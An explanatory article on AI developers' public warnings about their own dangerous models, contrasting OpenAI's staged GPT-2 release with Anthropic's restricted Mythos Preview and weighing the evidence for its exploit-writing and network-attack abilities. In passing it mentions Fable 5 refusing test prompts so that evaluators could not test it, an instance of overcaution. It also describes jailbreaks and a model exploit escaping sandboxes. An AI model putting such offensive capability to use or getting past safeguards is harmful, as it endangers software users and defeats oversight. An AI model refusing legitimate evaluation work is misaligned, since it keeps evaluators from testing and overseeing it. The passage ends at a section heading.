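# Public warnings about dangerous AI models: safety signal, marketing, and the cost when they are used against the developer

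## What a public warning about an AI model is, and why it is read in two ways

A capability warning is a developer's public statement that its own AI model can do serious harm or help people do it. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have issued such warnings since at least 2019, usually to explain why they are holding a model back or limiting who may use it. In the best-known recent case, the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws in the software that most of the world's computers run, and that the company did not plan to offer the model to the general public.

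It is odd for a business to warn the public that its own product is dangerous, and different audiences take different things from the warning. Software makers and governments learn that they should prepare for attacks. Customers and investors learn that the company thinks its model is stronger than its rivals' models. An official who wants to restrict the model can cite the developer's own words as a reason. The same warning can therefore protect the public, help sell the model and invite a ban, and the developer can't choose which of these will happen.

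### The basic terms

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a new model from its system card, in which the developer reports its tests, the risks it found and the safeguards it applied. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages and covers the model's hacking skill, its ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, and its misbehaviour during testing. Outside groups, including government bodies, ran some of the tests, but Anthropic ran many more and wrote up the results, so a system card is closer to a self-assessment than to an independent inspection.

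Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a deployed model from helping with harmful tasks. They limit what the model will do for a user but don't remove its underlying ability. For example, Anthropic released the next model in the line in two forms in June 2026. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners may use it. Giving a model only to selected users is called a restricted release.

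A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Because the safeguards leave the underlying ability in place, a developer that warns about a model and then sells a version with safeguards is asking the public to believe both that the danger is real and that the safeguards will hold.

The Mythos case also depends on the difference between finding a software flaw and exploiting it. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack built on that flaw. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, the cybersecurity professor Peter Swire describes an exploit as "something that somebody actually takes advantage of". *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's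 technical account of the model, describes a 16-year-old flaw that the model found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. An attacker could use the flaw to crash the program, but the team thought a working exploit would be hard to build. In the operating system FreeBSD, the model both found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gives an outsider complete control of a server over the internet.

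Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues had it try several hundred times to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. This jump mattered more to Anthropic than the bug-finding that made headlines. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that it was a primary motivation for limiting the release. They also explain why a "proof of concept", which demonstrates that a flaw exists and that an attacker can reach it, is still some way from a harmful attack. In a capability warning, a claim of thousands of vulnerabilities is weaker than it sounds, and weaker than a claim of working exploits.

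### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

The first famous warning of this kind concerned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, announced on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, whose count is a rough measure of a model's size). OpenAI had trained it on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening sentence, it could continue with a page or so of coherent prose, though it often needed a few tries and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

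*Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would not release the trained GPT-2 model because of its "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI feared the model could be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and mass-produced spam and phishing. It published a much smaller version along with a technical paper. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to give the field time to discuss how to publish such models. Most people remember GPT-2 as "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in the post.

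In May OpenAI named its approach "staged release", which means publishing larger and larger versions over time so that people can study the effects of each before the next comes out. The final stage came on 5 November, according to Synced (2019).

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI did alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Withheld the full model, its training code and its dataset |
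| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger versions with selected partners; published sample outputs for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | Published a technical report and a model agreement for sharing with researchers |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Released the code, the model itself and a tool for detecting its text |

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, written the day after the announcement, described the response of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to win media attention. The Next Web collected the jokes and complaints. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, joked that every new human can also spread fake news and asked whether people should therefore stop making babies. The language researcher Matt Gardner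 objected that OpenAI had briefed journalists under an embargo, while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) offered the theory that OpenAI knew reporters would cover a dangerous AI more eagerly than an improved one, and that the coverage would also raise the perceived value of its safety work.

Policy specialists, by contrast, were largely positive about OpenAI's decision, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Even those who did not think GPT-2 itself especially risky welcomed an attempt to set norms for publishing research that others could misuse. On a podcast panel reported by VentureBeat, OpenAI's Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage gave a modest reason for the decision, saying they were not highly confident that people would put the model to more good uses than bad. Anima Anandkumar of the chipmaker Nvidia,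 however, called the approach counterproductive.

Part of the quarrel came from how OpenAI had framed the news. According to The Next Web, its representatives later explained that they had not meant to suggest to journalists that they knew this model was dangerous. They had only been unsure that it was safe, and their concern was with text generators in general. But they had mentioned both the specific model and the general worry in the same email to reporters, who merged the two in their headlines and left out the hedges.

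When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss the model's potential for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had acted on it. Its research partners had found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. They had also found that readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already public (6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale), which made OpenAI more willing to release it. OpenAI added that it could not be aware of every threat and that a determined group could rebuild such a model without its help.

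The absence of misuse is poor evidence for or against the warning, because it fits both a harmless model and a delay that worked. Defenders and critics of the warning can therefore both cite the episode. The delay may have achieved little, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. But none of these groups had publicly released a full-sized copy by then, and several had adopted staged release themselves.

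The Stanford survey *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) treats the staged release of GPT-2 as a way to buy time, and proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access to future models. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on 42 interviews, examines it as a trial of new sharing practices in a field where open publication had been routine. The engineer Chip Huyen thought in 2019 that the staging had achieved little, because others could easily copy the work, but that it might set a useful precedent. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, which quotes Huyen, companies eventually stopped withholding models and instead began to test them, add safeguards and release them.

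GPT-2 returned to the news in 2026 as the obvious comparison for Mythos, partly because the same people were involved. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark all signed the 2019 post and later helped found Anthropic. Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had explained the decision to the press. Readers can take this history as evidence of a worry the three have held for seven years or, less sympathetically, as the reuse of a technique that had already worked once. The Algorithmic Bridge (2026), a newsletter, still leaves open whether the GPT-2 decision was a marketing gimmick, but leans towards treating the worry as genuine.

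### The Mythos Preview announcement of 2026

The public first heard of Mythos by accident. On 26 March 2026 the magazine Fortune revealed that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the files included a draft blog post about a model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". In the draft, Anthropic predicted a wave of similar models that would find and attack flaws faster than defenders could respond, and planned to give organisations that defend software early access. Anthropic blamed "human error" in setting up its publishing system, closed the store to searches and confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers.

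The leak gave both sides evidence. It showed that Anthropic had planned the warning, and the idea of helping defenders first, before any reporter asked about it. But the draft was laid out as a web page, with headings and a publication date, so it is evidence of what the company meant to tell the public and only weak evidence of what its staff privately believed. The same cache held a plan for an invitation-only retreat at an English country house, where Dario Amodei was to meet the heads of large European companies and guests would try unreleased Claude features. The drafts also gave cost as a reason for a slow launch. The model was "very expensive for us to serve", as quoted by The Decoder, and Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release.

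The official announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), followed on 7 April. The company claimed that only the most skilled humans could still match AI models at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It reported that its new model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering. One of its three examples was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was the FFmpeg flaw, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The third was a chain of flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, that let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine.

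Outsiders could inspect the flaws in these examples because the software's maintainers had fixed them. But Carlini and colleagues reported that more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and that publishing the details would be irresponsible. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from a document, for a number of the hidden flaws and attacks. Once the full report appears, anyone can recompute its fingerprint and confirm that Anthropic had that exact document in April. A hash can't show in advance that a flaw is serious, so readers had to rely on the company for that until independent testers published their own results.

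Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and in the system card it attributed the decision largely to the model's hacking skills. According to the card, the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic therefore held the model back by choice, with no rule of its own requiring it. The card's overall conclusion was that catastrophic risks "remain low", but the policy reserves the word "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. A wave of break-ins at hospitals and banks could be very bad and still fall well short of that. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February.

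Anthropic also meant the restriction to be temporary for models of this strength. It said it aimed to let its users deploy "Mythos-class" models at scale once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test those safeguards first on a less capable model.

Project Glasswing was the arrangement for using Mythos Preview in the meantime. Eleven outside organisations joined Anthropic at the launch:

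- the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia
- the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks
- the bank JPMorganChase
- the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software

More than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. All were to use the model for defence, finding and repairing flaws in their own systems and in shared open-source code before attackers had similarly powerful tools. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

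Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits are valued at Anthropic's own prices, so the $100 million is what participants would otherwise have paid, not what the programme cost the company. After the credits, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. By 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations.

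### Safety signal, advertisement, and words that others can use

Some readers take all this as a safety signal, a statement or act from which outsiders can learn that a danger is real or that the developer takes it seriously. They point out that a developer is the first to see what its model can do, and that if it keeps quiet, the people who maintain the world's software lose months they could spend fixing it. In their view, Anthropic also backed its warning with action. It gave up general sales of its most capable model, at least for a time, gave competitors such as Google access to it, and reported particular flaws that maintainers then confirmed by repairing them. A company that only wanted attention could have made the same claims and started selling the model immediately.

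Others see such warnings as marketing, because buyers take "dangerous" to mean "powerful", and they can cite reactions to the news. A legal columnist, in an article hosted on the website of Paul, Weiss, a large US law firm, declared talk of "AI hype" finished because a model too powerful for public release now existed. The columnist was treating the decision to withhold the model as proof of its quality. Swire called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, observed in the same article that organisations rarely suffer commercially by predicting calamity. The sceptics can add that the model was expensive to run anyway, that the partners in the restricted release were among the most valuable customers a software company could want, and that a rival soon did the same. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*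 (2026) introduces OpenAI's decision to keep its own GPT-5.4-Cyber from the general public with the words "Not to be outdone".

Both readings can be true. The software developer Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder, called such statements "a great way to build buzz" and in the same sentence said he expected that Anthropic's caution was warranted. Evidence that a company profits from a warning often doesn't show whether the warning is accurate, and vice versa.

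Arguments about a developer's motive also tend to overlook how others later use its warning. In a 2019 post, OpenAI urged governments to monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically. Anthropic went further in its 2026 post, saying that the consequences for national security could be severe, that the model's abilities could strengthen adversaries of the United States, and that governments had an essential role in assessing and reducing the risk. Such statements give officials grounds to act, whether they believe them or merely find them useful. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the successors to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic took them offline for every customer. A developer that expects officials to use its warnings against it has a reason to say less next time, even when the danger is real.

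## Measuring the danger before and after announcing it

A capability warning contains a factual claim, and other people can check it whatever the developer's motive was. Often the claim is too vague to check. "This model is dangerous" may mean that attackers can now do something they could not do before, or only that the model scored well in a laboratory exercise. To make the claim testable, a developer has to establish five things:

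- a harmful task, with some account of how close it comes to real damage (crashing a program in a test container is a long way from robbing a bank)
- a comparison with the models and tools that people already have, since attackers can use those anyway
- a fixed budget, so that the new model doesn't win merely because someone spent more on it
- a false positive rate, which here means the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be flaws (a model that flags every line of code will "find" every bug)
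- realistic defences, because a working network has patched software, monitoring and staff who respond to alarms

People argue most about how the model compares with others. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems), argues that Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos Preview collapses if older models can largely do the same things. The podcast host Rob Wiblin takes nearly the opposite view in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* He thinks society's response should depend on what the model can do in absolute terms. If rivals were equally capable, he would see that as a reason to worry more, because the skill would be spreading faster.

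Both are right, but about different decisions. Software makers' need to prepare for more attacks depends on what the best models can do, while the benefit of withholding a particular model depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. Anthropic used its warning to justify both steps, so it needed both kinds of evidence.

### The evidence at launch

By April, Anthropic had no conventional tests left that were hard enough for Mythos Preview. The model succeeded in all ten attempts at each of the 35 challenges Anthropic used from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles. The puzzles had become too easy to measure how much better the model was, so Carlini and colleagues had it search real software for unknown flaws, which it couldn't have memorised.

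The team put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, started copies of the model on the most promising files, and asked each copy to find a vulnerability. A final copy judged whether each report was real and interesting. About a thousand of these runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but the team pointed out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

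A fair comparison would have put an older model through the same thousand runs, but the team reported no such test. Newport notes in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that when Anthropic launched Opus 4.6, it said the model had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws. The increase from 500 to "thousands" could come from a better model or from more searching.

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, objected more broadly in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*. She said that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or given a false positive rate, and that by withholding the model it prevented other experts from validating its claims. Davi Ottenheimer, in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, complained that the system card's seven pages on hacking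 never mention fuzzers, the standard tools that feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes.

These complaints were mostly fair. Carlini and colleagues did point out in their technical account that fuzzers had missed the FFmpeg flaw, but one old bug doesn't show which method finds more for the same money. On accuracy, they reported that hired experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. They projected their estimate of thousands of serious flaws from that sample.

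Anthropic published one controlled comparison at launch. It gave each model one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two lowest levels and reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets. Both models had the same number of attempts, but spending on each may have differed.

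### Turning known flaws into attacks

The launch evidence was strongest on exploit development. The best-known result was that the new model produced 181 working Firefox exploits, compared with 2 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave the new model five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, so it succeeded in 72.4% of 250 attempts. The test used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that normally separates a web page from the rest of the computer.

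Nearly every successful attempt also relied on the same two bugs, because the model could look through all the crashes and pick the most promising ones. Anthropic repeated the test without those two bugs. The share of the model's attempts that ended in full control fell to 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, an online summary that gives the figures from the system card's charts. Opus 4.6's share fell to about zero.

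The 181 successes therefore came from repeated attacks on a handful of Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. That is still a clear advance, and picking the best bug from many is a skill attackers need. But "181 against 2" makes the model's demonstrated range of attacks look wider than it was.

By late May, two harder tests were available: ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, and ExploitGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions. Cheng and colleagues describe both.

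| Test | Starting point | Limit | Defences | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | 50 groups of known crashes | Five attempts per group | No browser sandbox | Mythos Preview 181 of 250, Opus 4.6 2 of 250 |
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the patch for each | 300 turns per attempt | The engine's own sandbox switched on | Mythos Preview 21 of 41, Opus 4.6 none |
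| ExploitGym | 898 known flaws, with source code and descriptions | Two hours per attempt | Switched off in the main test | Mythos Preview 157, Opus 4.6 15 |

ExploitBench is better controlled than ExploitGym. Every model used the same supporting software, a program scored the results, and the target had an important defence in place. Only one other model on the scoreboard took full control, for 2 of the 41 flaws, and it used proprietary supporting software. In ExploitGym each model ran in the software its developer recommended, so the gap partly reflects the quality of that software. Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, and ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts.

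Both tests give the model a flaw that someone has already found, so they support Anthropic's claim about exploits but don't test its claim about finding flaws. Even a model that fully succeeds on ExploitBench controls only something like one browser tab, and an attacker would need further flaws to take over the computer.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on expert-level hacking puzzles that no model could complete before April 2025. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the model succeeded on 73% of them. A real break-in takes many steps across several machines, so AISI also builds simulated networks to see whether a model can carry out the whole sequence. One test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take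 a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

AISI gave both models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which held the amount of computation roughly constant. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, and could probably have got further with more tokens.

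The defences were much less realistic. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. On a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the section of ordinary office computers and never finished.

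In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. On this one network, it had matched the April result that had seemed to set Mythos Preview apart.

AISI also estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. In February it calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend, but AISI couldn't tell by how much. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

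The evidence on stronger defences is mixed. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that an early version of the model found no new way out when outside testers put it in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. Carlini and colleagues, however, described an exploit that chained four flaws to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. That would be a breach of real defences, but at launch outsiders had only Anthropic's account of it.

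### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence published in June, estimated how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in hacking ability. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the progress of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached the score the line predicted for about seven months later (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). Most of the benchmarks measure exploitation, so Epoch AI applied the result to exploit development and not to hacking in general.

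The review also cleared up confusion over which version of Mythos Preview had been tested. Some evaluators had tested an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Project Glasswing's participants received a much stronger one on 7 April. People who called the two companies' models equal were often right about the version they had numbers for. Several older benchmarks added to the confusion because both models scored close to the maximum, so the results could not show a gap.

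At least one benchmark in the index seems to combine scores from different versions of the test. SCONE-bench is Anthropic's test of stealing from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Epoch AI gives Mythos Preview 100% on it, citing Anthropic's comment that the model exploited every vulnerability tested. Cheng and colleagues were describing an updated set of 12 contracts, while Epoch AI describes the benchmark as 405 older contracts and takes most other models' scores from an earlier chart. Epoch AI lists SCONE-bench among four tests behind much of the improvement, so seven months may be a little too high. The other three (ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's networks) still show a large jump.

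### Finding flaws, and paying to look for them

Discovery is harder to measure because the number of flaws found depends on how hard people look. That number is roughly the money spent multiplied by the flaws found per dollar. A company that quadruples its search budget will find more flaws even if it keeps the old model.

The most striking chart in Epoch AI's review shows the number of publicly recorded flaws of high or critical severity at 21 notable organisations. The number exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with Anthropic's free credits for Project Glasswing and with spending on Daybreak, an OpenAI programme. Epoch AI therefore left open how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

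The best evidence of a real improvement comes from Firefox. In its May update, Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Wiblin tried to separate the causes, though only roughly. Mozilla fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025. In February and March, with Opus 4.6 and new software for directing the search, it fixed about 65 a month. In April it fixed 423, including the 271 from Mythos Preview. Both the search software and the newer model appear to have helped, but nobody has published what Mozilla's searches cost in each period.

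The Firefox result is more impressive because Opus 4.6 had searched first and found some of the easier bugs. Mythos Preview still found many more.

Mythos's results on curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, came after the announcement and counted against the model. In May, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a Mythos report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives and the fifth was an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI counts four false positives, but Stenberg classes that bug separately.) The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and barely any of these were false positives. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools, and concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing".

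But those earlier tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. Someone else ran the Mythos scan for Stenberg, who doesn't know how many tokens it used. A short scan of unusually clean code can't show much about how the model compares with others. Epoch AI suggested that earlier models seem to have already found everything Mythos Preview could have found there. However, Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports that curl later had 12 more confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication. If these were in the code in May, the scan missed them.

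The sceptics' favourite evidence came from Stanislav Fort, who runs research at AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. In the tests reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight small, cheap models the function containing the FreeBSD flaw, and all eight spotted it. Only one recovered the full chain of reasoning for the subtler OpenBSD flaw. The prompt for that test told the models to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around, which is central to the flaw.

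A reader pointed out that one of the small models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort checked and found that most of the models did the same. Only one gave the right answer on both versions in all three runs. Without the false positive rate, "eight out of eight" is weak evidence that a model can tell vulnerable code from safe code. Fort acknowledged this, and that he had given the models the relevant piece of code. He argued that a good surrounding system can narrow the search and filter out mistakes, so defenders don't need one exclusive model.

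Other experiments had mixed results. According to the penetration tester's essay, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning products, gave several models the files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities, but none found either flaw. These failures are weaker evidence than they look, since Anthropic itself launched about a thousand runs on OpenBSD and could not predict which would succeed. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that a simple scanner using small models detected the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look. AISLE also found three more FreeBSD vulnerabilities after Anthropic had finished its own scan. It did not claim that its scanner had rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw, according to the essay.

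The security company XBOW, which had access to Mythos Preview, found it substantially better than earlier models at finding possible vulnerabilities, especially from source code, but thought the cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes. XBOW thus compared the models and judged their skill separately from their value for money. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, goes too far when he says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. The penetration tester reports that Schneier advises AISLE. Many of the companies praising Mythos Preview also have an interest, because they received free credits from Anthropic.

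### How many of the reported flaws were real and serious

The false positive rate that Khlaaf had asked for was published in May. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, well below the agreement on severity that Anthropic had reported in April. If the same share holds for all 6,202 flaws that the model rated high or critical, nearly 3,900 of them deserve that rating, and the claim of "thousands" is still correct.

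The software's maintainers were harsher still. Around September, Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among findings rated by both sides, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also questioned Anthropic's accuracy figures because its public ledger contained more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). That comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because fixes take time and the withdrawals made up only about 9% of the 2,736 findings in the ledger.

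A flaw can count as "real" in these statistics without being a useful discovery. The true positives on Anthropic's (2026) dashboard include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Garrity found 18 cases in which the maintainers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic told them about it.

Far fewer flaws have reached the stage of a repair. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the position on 22 May, and the dashboard has grown a great deal since:

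| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of disclosed | 6% | 12% |

By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% to be real. But Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 disclosures to maintainers without that review. The totals include findings by other Claude models, so they don't measure Mythos Preview alone.

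Schneier found the small number of patches "fishy". Anthropic says people can't verify and repair flaws as fast as the model finds them, and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. A shortage of volunteers is a plausible reason, and we can infer little from it about the model's ability, but it means outsiders must wait longer to inspect the evidence. Garrity also found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while the ledger listed only 202, and thought the published records needed closer review.

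### What held up, what was overstated and what outsiders could not test

Anthropic's claim about exploit development held up best. Different models attacked the same flaws under the same limits, and the gap between them remained when ExploitBench kept an important defence in place. The claim that the model could carry out long attacks by itself also held up for small networks that nobody was defending.

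Public claims about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws went beyond the evidence. The model was very good at finding them, but earlier models were already good at it, and nobody has published a comparison on real software at equal cost that would show how large the improvement was. Epoch AI thought the model's clearest advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered, but it also overrated the severity of many flaws.

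Some of the exaggeration came from other people. In April Wiblin called Mythos "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth", a line he later said he regretted. He had reasoned that a model able to find serious flaws in every major system could do what the best state hackers do. But a break-in may need several flaws that work together, and Anthropic had not published enough to show that Mythos could combine flaws in this way against fully patched Windows, Mac and Linux machines.

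The most dramatic claim about defended systems is among the hardest to check. In June, US senator Mark Warner relayed a general's account that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours during an authorised test. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* notes that the National Security Agency has issued no official statement about it. Outsiders can't compare this result with AISI's because they don't know what access the testers gave the model or which defences were active.

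The published tests also don't measure how much harm the model would add to what criminals already do. In Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official, said that adversaries had become very good without AI and that some ransomware attacks already take less than an hour. A model could pass every exploit test and still add little for such groups, while helping people with no training much more. Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers without security training had asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning, but gave no success rate or comparison with the same engineers using an older model.

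The next release, Fable 5, was harder for outsiders to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate it because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview had been easier to test in this respect, because Anthropic monitored what its selected users did with it but did not block their requests. An outside analysis described in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that Anthropic's documentation made its results sound more verifiable than they were. The analysis found similar limitations at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compared with competitors'.

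## Choosing whom to tell and how widely to release the model

A developer that finds a danger in its own model has to decide whom to tell and who may use the model. Companies usually announce both decisions together, but one doesn't determine the other. In September 2026, OpenAI publicly warned about a model and released it the same week. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had been telling the US government about their models' progress against encryption while the public heard very little.

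The main options, from the least public to the most, are these:

| Option | What it protects | What it gives away | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Details that would help attackers and rivals | Time for others to prepare, and the choice of date if the news leaks | Anthropic and Mythos Preview, before the leak of March 2026 |
| Tell the government privately | Details of the flaw, while officials plan a response | Some control over further research and publication | Anthropic's and OpenAI's cryptography findings, 2026 |
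| Give the model to selected partners | The partners' systems, and people who use their software | A head start for defenders outside the group | Project Glasswing, April 2026 |
| Announce the danger and delay the release | Time to build safeguards | Sales during the delay, and a hint to rivals about what is possible | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 |
| Announce the danger and withhold the model | The public, from misuse of that model | Sales of the model, and most chances for outsiders to test it | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |

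A company may use several of these approaches in turn. Over about six weeks, Anthropic went from saying nothing about Mythos Preview to bringing in a small group of testers, and then announced the model publicly.

### Saying nothing

Silence keeps attackers from learning that a particular attack is possible. Silence is hard to study because outsiders only hear about the secrets that came out. Mythos Preview was secret for about a month, until the leak of 26 March. Anthropic had meant to disclose it eventually, but after the leak it could no longer choose the date.

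A developer that stays silent is also betting that nobody else will soon find the same thing. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones and would match Mythos by November 2026 or sooner. If that is roughly right, such a secret would last months rather than years. That time helps only if people use it to fix the problem, which they can't do unless they know about it.

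### Telling the government first: the cryptography findings

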